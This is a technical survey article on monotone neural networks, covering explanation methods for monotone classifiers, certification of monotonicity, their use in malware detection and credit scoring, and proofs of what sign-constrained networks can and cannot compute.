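*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for explaining a monotone classifier's decision that needs only two evaluations per input. The method starts with two identical copies of the case, one called low and the other high. It takes the inputs in turn, setting each one to its minimum in the low copy and its maximum in the high copy. If both copies still get the same decision, the input is irrelevant and stays at those extremes. Otherwise, the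 method restores the input's real value in both copies and adds the input to the reason for the decision.

They illustrate this with a classifier for student grades. All marks run from 0 to 10, and the final score is

max(0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, project)

A score of 9 earns an A, 7 a B, 5 a C, 4 a D and 2 an E. One student got 10 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on homework and 0 on the optional project, and so has a score of 9.5 and an A. The table lists the marks in that order.

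| Input tested | Low copy | High copy | Grades | Part of the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 0, 10, 5, 0 | 10, 10, 5, 0 | C and A | Yes |
| Exam | 10, 0, 5, 0 | 10, 10, 5, 0 | E and A | Yes |
| Homework | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10, 0 | A and A | No |
| Project | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | A and A | No |

After eight evaluations, the reason for the A is that the student scored 10 in both the quiz and the exam. Any other student with those two scores has marks between the final low copy, (10, 10, 0, 0), and the final high copy, (10, 10, 10, 10). Both copies get an A, so every student in between does too. The reason is also minimal, because freeing the quiz mark alone already changed the grade, and freeing more inputs can only widen the range of grades.

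The method does not use the classifier's internal structure, so it works equally well for a neural network or a decision tree, as long as the classifier is monotone.

The order in which a method tests inputs can change which reason it returns. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a rule that outputs yes if x₁ is true or if x₂ and x₃ are both true. When all three are true, x₁ alone is a minimal reason, and so are x₂ and x₃ together. A method that tests x₁ first will drop it, because x₂ and x₃ are enough, and return the longer reason.

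Finding the shortest reason can be hard even for a monotone classifier. Suppose a lender has many overlapping groups of checks and approves anyone who passes at least one check in each group. For an applicant who passes everything, the shortest reason is the smallest set of checks that includes one from every group. Finding that set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

### Why not a different decision?

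A rejected applicant may care more about what could have changed the decision. Marques-Silva and colleagues define a second kind of explanation, a minimal set of inputs that could change the decision if they varied while the rest stayed fixed.

The method for finding one works in the opposite direction. It starts with every input free, so the low copy of the student has all zeros and gets an F, while the high copy has all tens and gets an A. Fixing the quiz at its real mark of 10 leaves grades of E and A. The grade can still change, so the quiz can stay fixed. Fixing the exam at 10 as well would give both copies an A, so the exam has to stay free. Fixing the homework and project marks still leaves grades of E and A, so they can stay fixed too. The explanation is therefore the exam alone. Testing the exam first would have given the quiz alone.

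Every explanation of this kind shares at least one input with every sufficient reason. If they had no input in common, varying the inputs in the explanation could change the decision even while the inputs in the sufficient reason stayed fixed, but fixing those inputs guarantees that the decision stays the same. An applicant can learn from the explanation which inputs matter, but not how far they would have to change or whether such a change is possible.

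A decision may have too many explanations to list. Suppose a classifier requires a pass in at least 10 of 20 checks. For someone who passes all 20, any 10 checks form a minimal sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 such reasons. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete even to decide whether a decision has more than N/2 explanations of one kind, where N is the number of inputs.

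In the experiments, listing every explanation was easy. Decisions had an average of 2.35 explanations of both kinds on a dataset about cars' fuel consumption and 9.09 on a medical dataset.

They also compared their sufficient reasons with those of Anchor, a popular heuristic method that doesn't use monotonicity. On a monotone decision tree for bankruptcy risk, Anchor called the classifier 1,217 times on average, compared with 24 for their method. The guaranteed reasons were also slightly shorter, averaging 2.0 inputs compared with Anchor's 2.18. In 64 per cent of the 39 cases, Anchor's explanation also applied to at least one input that the classifier put in a different class. The same was true of 19 per cent of Anchor's explanations on the medical dataset.

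People may not need a guarantee that holds for every possible value of the other inputs. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) study reasons that hold for a chosen share of those values, such as 95 per cent. They prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can find minimal reasons of this kind for monotone decision trees, but that none can do so for all decision trees unless P = NP. The positive result extends to other monotone models if counting the inputs they accept is easy, which it generally isn't for neural networks.

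### Certifying monotonicity without constraining every weight

A network can be monotone even if some of its weights are negative, so forbidding negative weights rules out some monotone networks unnecessarily. For example, the slope of y = 2ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) is 0 when x is below −1, 2 between −1 and 0, and 1 above 0, so y never falls as x increases.

The alternative is to train a network without requiring nonnegative weights and then check whether it is monotone. An auditor can show that it is not by finding one pair of inputs for which the output moves in the wrong direction. But Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone as co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can determine for every network whether such a pair exists unless P = NP.

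Spot checks can miss cases where a network breaks a rule it was trained to follow. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict reoffending from criminal records. The predicted risk was supposed to rise with four inputs, such as the number of earlier convictions, and a training penalty discouraged violations. For one defendant, the prediction never moved the wrong way when the researchers varied each of the four inputs separately. But they found another record that received a higher risk score than the defendant's, even though it was no worse on any of the four inputs and identical on everything else.

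Their solution combines the penalty with an exact check. In a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

the slope with respect to one input is the sum of aᵢ times that input's weight, taken over the active hidden units. A solver searches the patterns of active units that some input can produce, looking for a negative slope. If it finds one, the researchers increase the penalty tenfold and train again.

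With 100 hidden units, the check took less than four seconds on a machine with 48 processor cores. But Liu and colleagues say an exact solution becomes impractical with around 1,000 on-or-off variables. They therefore cut deeper networks into two-layer blocks and require every block to be monotone. This guarantees that the whole network is monotone, but it also rejects some monotone networks whose blocks are not all monotone.

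The extra freedom seems to improve accuracy a little. On three classification datasets, the certified networks scored 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points higher than networks of the same size with nonnegative weights. The largest gap is uncertain because accuracy on that dataset varied by one point or more between runs. Nonnegative-weight networks were also at a particular disadvantage with ReLUs. As Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, ReLU networks with nonnegative weights can represent only convex functions.

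Because of this freedom, readers can no longer verify the guarantee by looking at the weights. In one certified network, the product of the weights was negative along 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from monotone inputs to the output.

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) presents COMET, a tool that corrects a network's predictions instead of its weights. Suppose a network values otherwise identical houses with two, three and four rooms at $200,000, $250,000 and $240,000. For the four-room house, COMET searches for the highest prediction for any such house with four rooms or fewer, and returns $250,000. The corrected predictions are always monotone, because allowing more rooms can only add houses to the search.

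This correction was often necessary. The best ordinary network violated monotonicity for up to half of the examples in the fuel-consumption data and up to 98 per cent in another dataset. Correcting the predictions hardly affected accuracy.

COMET moves the extra computation from training to use. Each prediction needs a new search, which took a few seconds and takes longer for larger networks. Searching the whole input space for the worst violation would have taken about 48 minutes for a single feature. Even a few seconds add up when an auditor needs many evaluations. Marques-Silva and colleagues took 106 seconds on average to explain each of COMET's predictions, and nearly all of that time was spent running the classifier.

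### Bounds for networks that are not monotone

Some tasks need outputs that rise and then fall. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build such networks by subtracting one monotone network from another:

f(x) = g(x) − h(x)

Over a box, f is at least g at the lowest corner minus h at the highest, and at most g at the highest corner minus h at the lowest. These bounds always hold but are rarely exact, because g and h take the same input, which cannot be at both corners at once.

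They give the example of f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. One way to write it is

g(x) = x, h(x) = 2 max(x − 1, 0)

This gives bounds of −2 and 2. A better choice is

g(x) = min(x, 1), h(x) = max(x − 1, 0)

which gives −1 and 1. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that no choice can do better over the whole range, because the distance between the bounds is at least the total amount by which the function rises and falls, here 1 + 1 = 2. An auditor can still get the exact answer by splitting the range at x = 1. With the second choice, the bounds on each half are 0 and 1.

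Training can favour g and h that give tight bounds. On a test function with a single input, the range computed for an eight-layer network was on average 5 per cent wider than the range found by sampling. α-CROWN, a standard method for bounding ordinary networks, gave a range only 0.2 per cent wider than the sampled one but took 20,600 times as long. The tests covered only small regression problems, so they don't show whether this works for large networks.

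### Unreadable units and inputs without a direction

None of these guarantees makes the hidden units readable. The 99-neuron code built from overlapping triples has only nonnegative weights, so two evaluations would give exact bounds on any of its outputs, even though every neuron is polysemantic.

Sufficient reasons can also be hard to read. If a decision depends on a thousand inputs that each contribute a little, a minimal reason may list hundreds of them.

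The guarantees are also useful only if a higher value of each input has a consistent meaning. A higher exam mark is better, but a brighter pixel can be evidence for one digit and against another. Brightening the middle of a 0 can turn it into an 8, while brightening the middle of a 1 changes little. Words have the same problem, because "not" can make a review more positive or more negative depending on what follows. The numbers that identify tokens in a language model are arbitrary labels, so their order has no meaning.

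A designer can avoid this problem by letting an ordinary network compute features and making only the later layers monotone. Liu and colleagues did this with a network that distinguished pairs of handwritten digits. Ordinary layers fed two units, A and B, and the probability of the first digit had to rise with A and fall with B. In the examples they show, erasing the pixels that mattered most to A made a 2 look like a 7. When they chose the corresponding pixels using a network without the constraint, erasing them made little visible difference.

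This suggests that the constraint encouraged A to respond to meaningful parts of the digit, although the evidence is a few pictures from three pairs of digits. The proof of monotonicity starts at A and B, so it doesn't limit how a change to the image affects them.

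## How have monotone models performed in security and credit scoring?

People often agree on whether a feature makes a file more likely to be dangerous or a borrower more likely to be risky, whereas pixels and words rarely have such an agreed direction. Security companies and credit bureaus have therefore put monotone models into use, and several studies have measured how much the constraint hurts performance.

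### Evidence that can only raise the alarm

An ordinary malware detector uses signs that a program is harmless as well as signs that it is malicious. An attacker can therefore add harmless material to a malicious program until the detector no longer flags it. In a Windows program, this material can go in sections that never run, so it doesn't affect what the program does.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, used nonnegative weights to prevent this. In the simplest version, each feature xᵢ is 1 if the program has it and 0 if not, and the detector raises the alarm when

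w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ |b|

where b is a negative bias. Suppose two suspicious features have weights of 3 and 2, and the threshold is 4. A program with both scores 5 and triggers the alarm. An ordinary detector might give some harmless feature a weight of −2, so adding that feature would lower the score to 3. If no weight is negative, nothing the attacker adds can lower the score. The attacker has to remove a suspicious feature, which may break the program.

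Training pushes the weights of features typical of harmless programs to zero, but those programs still help to set the threshold. The defence doesn't stop someone from making a harmless program look malicious, but few people have a reason to.

Fleshman and colleagues tested MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a file, and a simpler detector that looks for particular six-byte sequences. They also tested spam filters on two collections of emails. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model but could only add content. The table shows percentages, and accuracy was measured without an attack.

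| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, nonnegative | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, nonnegative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1 | 89.4 | 95.4 | 0.6 |
| Six-byte sequences | 95.5 | 91.1 | 100 | 0 |
| Spam, 2006 emails | 96.5 | 82.6 | 100 | 0 |
| Spam, 2007 emails | 99.7 | 93.6 | 100 | 0 |

Adding 41 byte sequences was enough to get every malicious file past the simpler detector. The ordinary spam filters failed after the attacker added seven words to each message in the 2006 collection, or four to each message in the 2007 collection.

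Most of MalConv's lost accuracy came from missed malware. It caught 97.2 per cent of malicious files without the constraint and 88.8 per cent with it. Fleshman and colleagues consider the drop acceptable because antivirus companies would rather miss some malware than block legitimate programs.

The loss of accuracy is harder to accept in spam filtering, where the constrained filter missed 18 per cent of the spam in the 2006 collection. If the test emails had the same share of spam as the whole collection, the reported figures imply that the filter also blocked about 15 per cent of legitimate messages.

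The constraint reduced accuracy less for Android apps. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) used it to reduce evasion from 96.7 per cent to zero. The network missed 6.29 per cent of malicious apps with or without the constraint, but false alarms rose from 0.21 to 0.75 per cent. At those rates, the 129,013 apps in the collection would produce about 930 false alarms instead of 260.

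Kouzemtchenko also tried penalizing negative weights instead of forbidding them, but this did worse on every measure, possibly because a later layer can multiply a small negative weight by a large positive one.

### A weaker result for images

Fleshman and colleagues also tested image classifiers, which normally choose the class with the highest score. An attacker can make such a classifier label a cat as a potato by adding evidence of a potato, without removing any evidence of a cat. The researchers therefore gave the network a separate yes-or-no output for each class.

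Accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.3 to 91.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 72.2 to 71.7 per cent on CIFAR-100. But the constraint applied only to the final fully connected layers, so the earlier layers could still subtract one input from another. The constrained networks resisted attacks meant to cause high-confidence errors, but were easier to fool into low-confidence ones. Stronger attacks than the two in the main experiments defeated the defence.

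### Where the malware guarantee failed

In theory, adding content to a file should never have helped it evade the constrained MalConv, but 0.6 per cent of files did evade it this way because of how it handles short files. MalConv fills the unused space with a special padding value, which it had learned to count as slight evidence of malware, probably because malicious files in the training data were smaller on average. Adding a section to a file replaced some of the padding and so lowered the score, and random bytes worked just as well as carefully chosen ones.

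*MAL2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2022) reports that later studies found attackers could still evade the constrained MalConv by adding content. It attributes this to the model's embedding layer, which replaces each byte with a list of numbers from a table. Byte values are arbitrary labels, so a higher byte value can map to lower numbers, even if the table contains no negative numbers.

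Their own detector, Mal2GCN, uses features with a clearer direction. It counts how often each function in a program uses any of 1,000 selected system calls and text strings. Graph layers combine the counts of functions that call one another, and a classifier then classifies the program using the average over all functions.

Kargarnovin and colleagues made 2,000 variants of one malicious program by inserting harmless-looking code that never runs. They then constrained different parts of the detector.

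| Part with nonnegative weights | Variants detected (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.05 |
| Classifier only | 8.55 |
| Graph layers only | 98.85 |
| Both | 100 |

Both the graph layers and the classifier need nonnegative weights. If m counts suspicious calls and c counts harmless ones, unconstrained graph layers can compute ReLU(m − c), which falls as the attacker adds harmless calls. If the classifier has positive weights, its output falls too. If only the graph layers have nonnegative weights, the classifier can subtract c from m instead.

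Constraining both parts lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 97.44 to 96.41 per cent. In the same study, the constraint lowered MalConv's accuracy from 94.98 to 90.50 per cent. The constrained MalConv also detected fewer of the variants, catching less than 0.1 per cent of them.

Mal2GCN's guarantee also has a gap, because it covers only code added to existing functions. The classifier averages values across functions, so adding a new function could lower the score. For example, adding a function with a value of 0 to two with values of 6 and 2 lowers the average from 4 to 2.67. The experiment inserted code only into existing functions, so the 100 per cent result doesn't cover this attack.

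### Choosing features that attackers cannot lower

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) first considered how an attacker could easily change each feature. They used decision trees instead of a neural network, but the monotonicity guarantee works the same way.

An attacker can easily add library imports to a program but can't easily remove the ones it needs, so imports can safely raise the malware score but not lower it. A digital signature from a trusted company is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so it can safely lower the score. Incer and colleagues dropped features that attackers can easily change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts.

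The resulting detector caught 62 per cent of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a drop of about 13 per cent from an ordinary detector that used all the features. The researchers call this drop the "cost of security".

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) show in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* how much a detector's performance depends on its features. They compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, with 40 hand-picked features that are hard for an attacker to reduce. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Robustness is the share of 200 malicious files still detected after eight kinds of attack.

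| Features | Network | AUC (%) | Robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | Ordinary | 89.9 | 100 |
| Hand-picked | Monotone | 69.0 | 100 |
| EMBER | Ordinary | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| EMBER | Monotone | 87.4 | 71.5 |
| EMBER, recombined | Monotone (ERDALT) | 93.0 | 96.0 |

With the hand-picked features, no attack succeeded against either network. Only the monotone network has a guarantee, but it is much less accurate. With the EMBER features, the monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one. Some EMBER features are proportions, such as the share of a file's readable text made up of a particular character, and an attacker can lower these by adding other characters.

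ERDALT addresses this by learning combinations of features that known attacks don't reduce. For example, if an attacker replaces the system call CreateFile with the equivalent CreateFileEx, one count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1. Their sum stays the same, so a monotone network can safely use it. The guarantee holds only if the training examples cover every kind of change the attacker can make, so the 96.0 per cent is a test result and not a proven bound.

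Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone function of suitably processed features. A detector is robust here if the attacker's available changes can never switch its output from "malicious" to "harmless". The processed feature could be the detector's own output, which makes the result less surprising than it sounds. Requiring monotonicity therefore need not rule out an accurate robust detector, but the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can find suitable features or understand them.

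### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft began using monotone models in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, inspired by the work of Incer and colleagues. Geoff McDonald of the Defender research team described them in a 2019 company blog post. The models were logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers and so are simpler than neural networks.

The monotone models detected less malware overall than the ordinary ones, so Microsoft ran both kinds. McDonald reported that one monotone model was alone in blocking malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. The post gives no false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show all the model's drawbacks.

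Running a monotone model alongside an ordinary one avoids much of the loss in accuracy, but the guarantee depends on how the service combines them. If the monotone model can block a file on its own, adding harmless content to the file cannot unblock it. Averaging the scores weakens this protection, because a low score from the ordinary model could outweigh a high score from the monotone one.

Microsoft's models also did not use digital signatures, which Incer and colleagues had considered safe. Attackers had obtained trusted certificates by impersonating legitimate businesses, and the LockerGoga ransomware was signed with one. A model that counted signatures in a program's favour would still be monotone, but its guarantee would rest on the false assumption that attackers can't obtain them.

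Monotone models can also monitor programs while they run. The models in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* take a log of a program's activity as input, and new lines can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious. Later harmless activity therefore can't cancel an alarm.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation gives lenders a different motive for using monotone models. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to disclose the specific reasons, either in the refusal or on request. *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* (2019) notes that the rules don't prescribe a method of credit analysis. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 classes systems used to grant credit to individuals as high-risk. Banco de España, Spain's central bank, explains that developers and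 users must assess the risks of these systems before putting them into use.

Lenders commonly find the reasons by calculating how many points an applicant loses on each input compared with that input's best possible value. Suppose a score starts at 850 and falls by 40 for each debt in collection and by 15 for each recent credit application. Someone with two such debts and three applications loses 80 points for the debts and 45 for the applications, so the debts come first on the list.

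This method requires knowing the best value of each input. That value is always at the same end of the input's range in a monotone model, but in an unconstrained network it may be in the middle, at the wrong end, or different for different applicants.

The credit bureau Equifax developed a monotone network called NeuroDecision for this purpose. Equifax's *Explainable AI in Practice* (2020) describes how training penalizes any path from an input to the output whose weights have a negative product, until no such paths remain. Individual weights can still be negative, because two negative weights on the same path have a positive product. For example, −ReLU(−x) never falls as x rises.

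*Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, 2021) compared NeuroDecision with an unconstrained network that predicted defaults on car loans. The unconstrained network gave borrowers higher scores for having more money past due, which the paper attributes to correlations between inputs. SHAP, a popular post hoc method that divides a score among the inputs, did not solve this kind of problem. It can describe how the model scores borrowers, but it doesn't correct a model that gives higher scores for more debt.

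They also tried explaining a NeuroDecision network with a simpler model fitted to the same data. For 95 per cent of consumers, the reasons derived from the two models were different or in a different order. This is a good argument for deriving the reasons from the model used to make the decision.

Another of their comparisons is less persuasive. They report that 99.79 per cent of the unconstrained network's reasons differed in content or order from NeuroDecision's, but this doesn't show that all of them were wrong, because two reasonable models can rely on different inputs when those inputs are correlated.

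McBurnett and colleagues, who all worked for Equifax, conclude that consumers who act on NeuroDecision's reasons will always improve their scores. Monotonicity guarantees only that the score won't fall, and only if no other input gets worse. Paying off a loan could change several inputs at once. Some reasons are also hard to act on. In a model for European loans, one applicant lost the most points on an input that combined type of dwelling with income.

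FICO, which produces widely used American credit scores, has also developed monotone networks. Its *Trusted AI* presents monotonicity as a way to use neural networks in regulated areas such as credit. More recently, *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, by Zoldi and Nalborski, described a FICO design that restricts the connections instead. Each hidden unit has only two inputs, and only three or four units can contribute to a decision, matching the number of reasons lenders usually give. This design addresses a problem that monotonicity does not solve, since a hidden unit in a monotone network may combine dozens of inputs.

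### What monotonicity costs lenders

The published comparisons come mainly from Equifax, which sells NeuroDecision. Its *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) reports a test on three years of consumer loans from Banco Sabadell, supervised by the Spanish central bank. The table shows how much better each model predicted defaults than logistic regression did on data from a later period than the training data.

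| Model | Improvement (%) |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 3.5 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 2.6 |
| NeuroDecision | 2.0 |
| Unconstrained neural network | 1.9 |
| Random forest | 1.3 |

The constraint reduced the boosted trees' improvement by about a quarter but did not worsen the neural network's performance. Equifax also reports that NeuroDecision would have led to 25 per cent fewer rejected applicants while keeping risk within the bank's limits.

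Results from Britain were mixed, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking of borrowers. For low-risk borrowers in a later period, NeuroDecision scored 56.5, compared with 55.4 for an unconstrained network and 55.8 for the existing logistic regression. For high-risk borrowers it scored 30.5, compared with 31.1 for the unconstrained network and 32.9 for the logistic regression, though Equifax warns that this result may be unreliable.

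These losses in performance are much smaller than those for spam filters, probably because credit models can still use evidence in an applicant's favour. A higher income can lower the predicted risk, whereas a spam filter that spammers can't evade by adding words must ignore every word that suggests a message is legitimate.

### Agreeing on a direction

Even in credit scoring, risk rises with some inputs over part of their range and falls over the rest. British borrowers who use about 10 per cent of their credit-card limit default less often than those who use more or less. Equifax handles this by splitting the percentage used, u, into two inputs, min(u, 10) and max(u, 10). Predicted risk can then decrease with the first input and increase with the second.

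Categories such as "private tenant", "living with parents" and "outright owner" have no natural order. Equifax ranks them by their average effect in a logistic regression and requires the network to keep this order for every applicant. This makes the explanations consistent, but the order comes from the data, so an auditor has less reason to trust it than the rule that more unpaid debt should never improve a score.

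An auditor can review the direction assigned to each input without understanding the hidden units. One of the NeuroDecision models that McBurnett and colleagues describe has 30 inputs, so a credit expert could check each direction. MalConv reads up to 2.1 million bytes, and no expert could say which direction any of them should have.

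## How much can a sign-constrained network still compute?

Monotone detectors lose some accuracy that more data or extra units cannot recover, because networks with nonnegative weights cannot represent certain functions. The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), which takes two inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* illustrates this with a hypothetical deer for which green straight leaves and red curved leaves are toxic, while green curved leaves and red straight leaves are safe. The deer cannot identify the toxic leaves from colour alone or shape alone.

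A monotone network cannot compute XOR. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1) never lowers an input, so the output can't fall along the way, but XOR goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The network must therefore be wrong by at least ½ at one of these points, which is no better than always outputting ½.

Reversing an input's sign, as designers do for debt in a credit score, doesn't help with XOR, because each input sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it. The same paper shows that a monotone classifier also cannot pick out a closed region, such as the healthy values of two blood measurements surrounded by unhealthy ones.

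One negative weight is enough to compute XOR:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁, x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

This is a Dale network, since the inputs and one hidden unit only excite and the other hidden unit only inhibits.

A network with only nonnegative weights can also compute XOR if it receives the complements 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂ as extra inputs:

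y = ReLU(x₁ + (1 − x₂) − 1) + ReLU((1 − x₁) + x₂ − 1)

The two terms equal ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so y is the distance between x₁ and x₂. The subtraction happens earlier, when the inputs are prepared.

### Monotone functions that ReLU networks miss

Networks with nonnegative weights and ReLUs cannot compute XOR, because XOR is not monotone. They also cannot compute many monotone functions, because every function they compute is convex. A ReLU is convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards. Adding convex functions with nonnegative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying a ReLU to the result.

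Mikulincer and Reichman give the example of the square root between 0 and 1, which always rises but bends downwards. Every such network misses it by at least 1/8 somewhere. Suppose the error is never more than e. The output is at most e at 0 and at most 1 + e at 1. Because the output is convex, it never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so at ¼ it is at most ¼ + e. The square root of ¼ is ½, so the output there must also be at least ½ − e. Together, these bounds require e to be at least 1/8. The straight line x + 1/8 achieves this error, so adding units or layers can't reduce it further.

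This limit matters in practice because many effects weaken as a quantity grows. An extra £1,000 of income probably improves a poor applicant's ability to repay a loan more than a rich one's, and a convex score can't represent that.

Threshold units, which output 1 if their total reaches zero and 0 otherwise, don't have this problem. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers of them, with nonnegative weights, can approximate any continuous monotone function as closely as desired. Their network works from a list of examples sorted by their correct outputs. For house prices, it would work as follows:

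1. For each example house and each input, a unit checks whether the new house has at least as high a value.
2. For each example, a unit checks whether the new house passed on every input.
3. For each example, a unit checks whether the new house passed for that example or for any example later in the list.
4. The output adds up the price steps from each example to the next, for all the units that are on in the third layer.

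If the example houses cost $100,000, $150,000 and $200,000, and a new house matches or beats the middle one but not the most expensive, the network outputs $100,000 + $50,000 = $150,000.

Anyone could say in words what each of these units does. But the network is just a lookup table, and its examples have to cover a fine grid of possible inputs. With d inputs and a permitted error of ε, the construction uses

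(d + 2)(L√d/ε)ᵈ

units, where L limits how steeply the function can rise. For ten inputs, L = 1 and an error of 0.1, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ units.

Unrestricted threshold networks need only two layers to approximate any continuous function. With nonnegative weights, two layers are too few even for monotone functions of two inputs. Suppose the output should be 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). These data are monotone because raising the inputs never lowers the correct output. If a unit is off at (0, 0) and on at (1, 1), then w₁ + w₂ reaches its threshold. Twice the larger weight is at least w₁ + w₂, so the unit is also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2). The outputs at those two points must therefore add up to at least 1, although both should be 0. Mikulincer and Reichman's own example leaves out (0, 0), but without that point two units and an output bias of −1 fit the data, with one unit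 on when x₁ is at least 1 and the other when x₂ is. Mikulincer and Reichman leave open whether three layers would be enough.

Nonnegative weights also increase the number of units needed to memorize examples. Suppose that n examples form a chain in which no input decreases from one example to the next, and each example has a different correct output. Once a threshold unit in the first layer switches on, it stays on for the rest of the chain, so the layer needs about n units. An unrestricted network can memorize the examples with a number of units proportional to √n if they are not too close together. For 10,000 examples, that means about 10,000 units with nonnegative weights and some multiple of 100 without the restriction.

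### An exponential gap

Mikulincer and Reichman proved that some monotone functions require large monotone networks, even though small unrestricted networks exist for them. The enormous size of the lookup table wasn't enough to show this, because a smaller monotone construction might have existed.

Their proof relies on results from the 1980s about circuits, which compute with true-or-false values. A monotone circuit contains AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. In 1985 Alexander Razborov studied the problem of deciding whether each worker in a group can be given a different job that they are qualified for. Gaining a qualification never makes this impossible, so the function is monotone, and fast algorithms can compute it. But Razborov proved that the size of a monotone circuit for this problem must grow faster than any polynomial.

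Éva Tardos widened the gap in 1988 with another monotone function, whose inputs encode which pairs of points in a graph are joined. Its value always lies between the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another and the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. A circuit with NOT gates can compute the function with polynomially many gates, but a monotone circuit needs exponentially many.

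Mikulincer and Reichman extended this result to neural networks. A monotone circuit of polynomial size can compute any threshold unit with nonnegative weights, so a small monotone network for the Tardos function could be converted into a small monotone circuit. Tardos had proved that no such circuit exists. To allow inputs between 0 and 1, they treated each input as the probability that a connection exists in a graph and took the function's average value. An unrestricted network can estimate this average by computing the function for a fixed collection of sample graphs.

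Subtraction can greatly reduce the number of units a network needs, even for a function that never decreases as its inputs increase. For some such functions of d inputs, a monotone threshold network needs at least e^(d^α) units to approximate the function to within ½, where α is a positive constant. An unrestricted network can approximate the same function to within any fixed error using only polynomially many units in d.

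This lower bound rests on no unproved hypothesis, and it would hold even if P equalled NP.

This result applies only to threshold units, and Mikulincer and Reichman say that extending it to sigmoids, which are smooth versions of the threshold, would take new ideas. It also concerns the worst error on any input, so a small monotone network might still do well on average and fail only on graphs that rarely occur.

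### Changing the activation or reversing every weight

The trouble with the square root comes from the combination of nonnegative weights and ReLUs, and Sartor and colleagues found two ways around it. One is to alternate the ReLU, which is flat on the left, with its mirror image min(0, z), which is flat on the right. Together they can imitate a threshold unit:

ReLU(min(0, αx − ½) + 1)

This function rises from 0 to 1 as αx goes from −½ to ½, so it is almost a step function when α is large. Sartor and colleagues proved that four layers with nonnegative weights can then approximate any monotone function, as they can with threshold units.

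Their other solution is to keep the ReLU and require every weight to be zero or negative. A unit with such weights falls when its inputs rise, but the next layer reverses the direction again, so a network with an even number of layers is still monotone. For example, a two-layer network whose weights are both −1 computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) = min(x, 1)

This function bends downwards at 1, which no ReLU network with nonnegative weights can do. Sums with more terms of the same kind can approximate the square root as closely as desired, and four layers are enough for any monotone function. Every unit in such a network is inhibitory, so it also obeys Dale's principle. Requiring every unit to be inhibitory is therefore less restrictive than allowing no inhibitory units.

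These theorems establish which functions a network can approximate, but the network may have to be large. Sartor and colleagues also aimed to make training easier. Designers had usually avoided the convexity problem by using sigmoids, which have bounded outputs and flat ends that give training very little signal. In one version of Sartor and colleagues' method, the weights can take either sign, and the activation function changes with the sign to keep the network monotone. Someone who inspected only the signs of those weights could not tell that the network is monotone.

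### How much one unit can remember

Sign constraints also reduce how much a single unit can learn. A perceptron is one threshold unit that sorts patterns into two classes. Suppose it has n inputs, each −1 or 1, and we assign random patterns to the two classes at random. In 1987 Elizabeth Gardner calculated that a large perceptron can usually learn the assignment for up to 2n patterns but not for more. Two years later, Amit, Campbell and Wong showed that fixing the sign of every weight in advance halves this limit to n. The choice of signs doesn't matter, because reversing an input has the same effect as reversing its weight, and random patterns are still random after an input is reversed.

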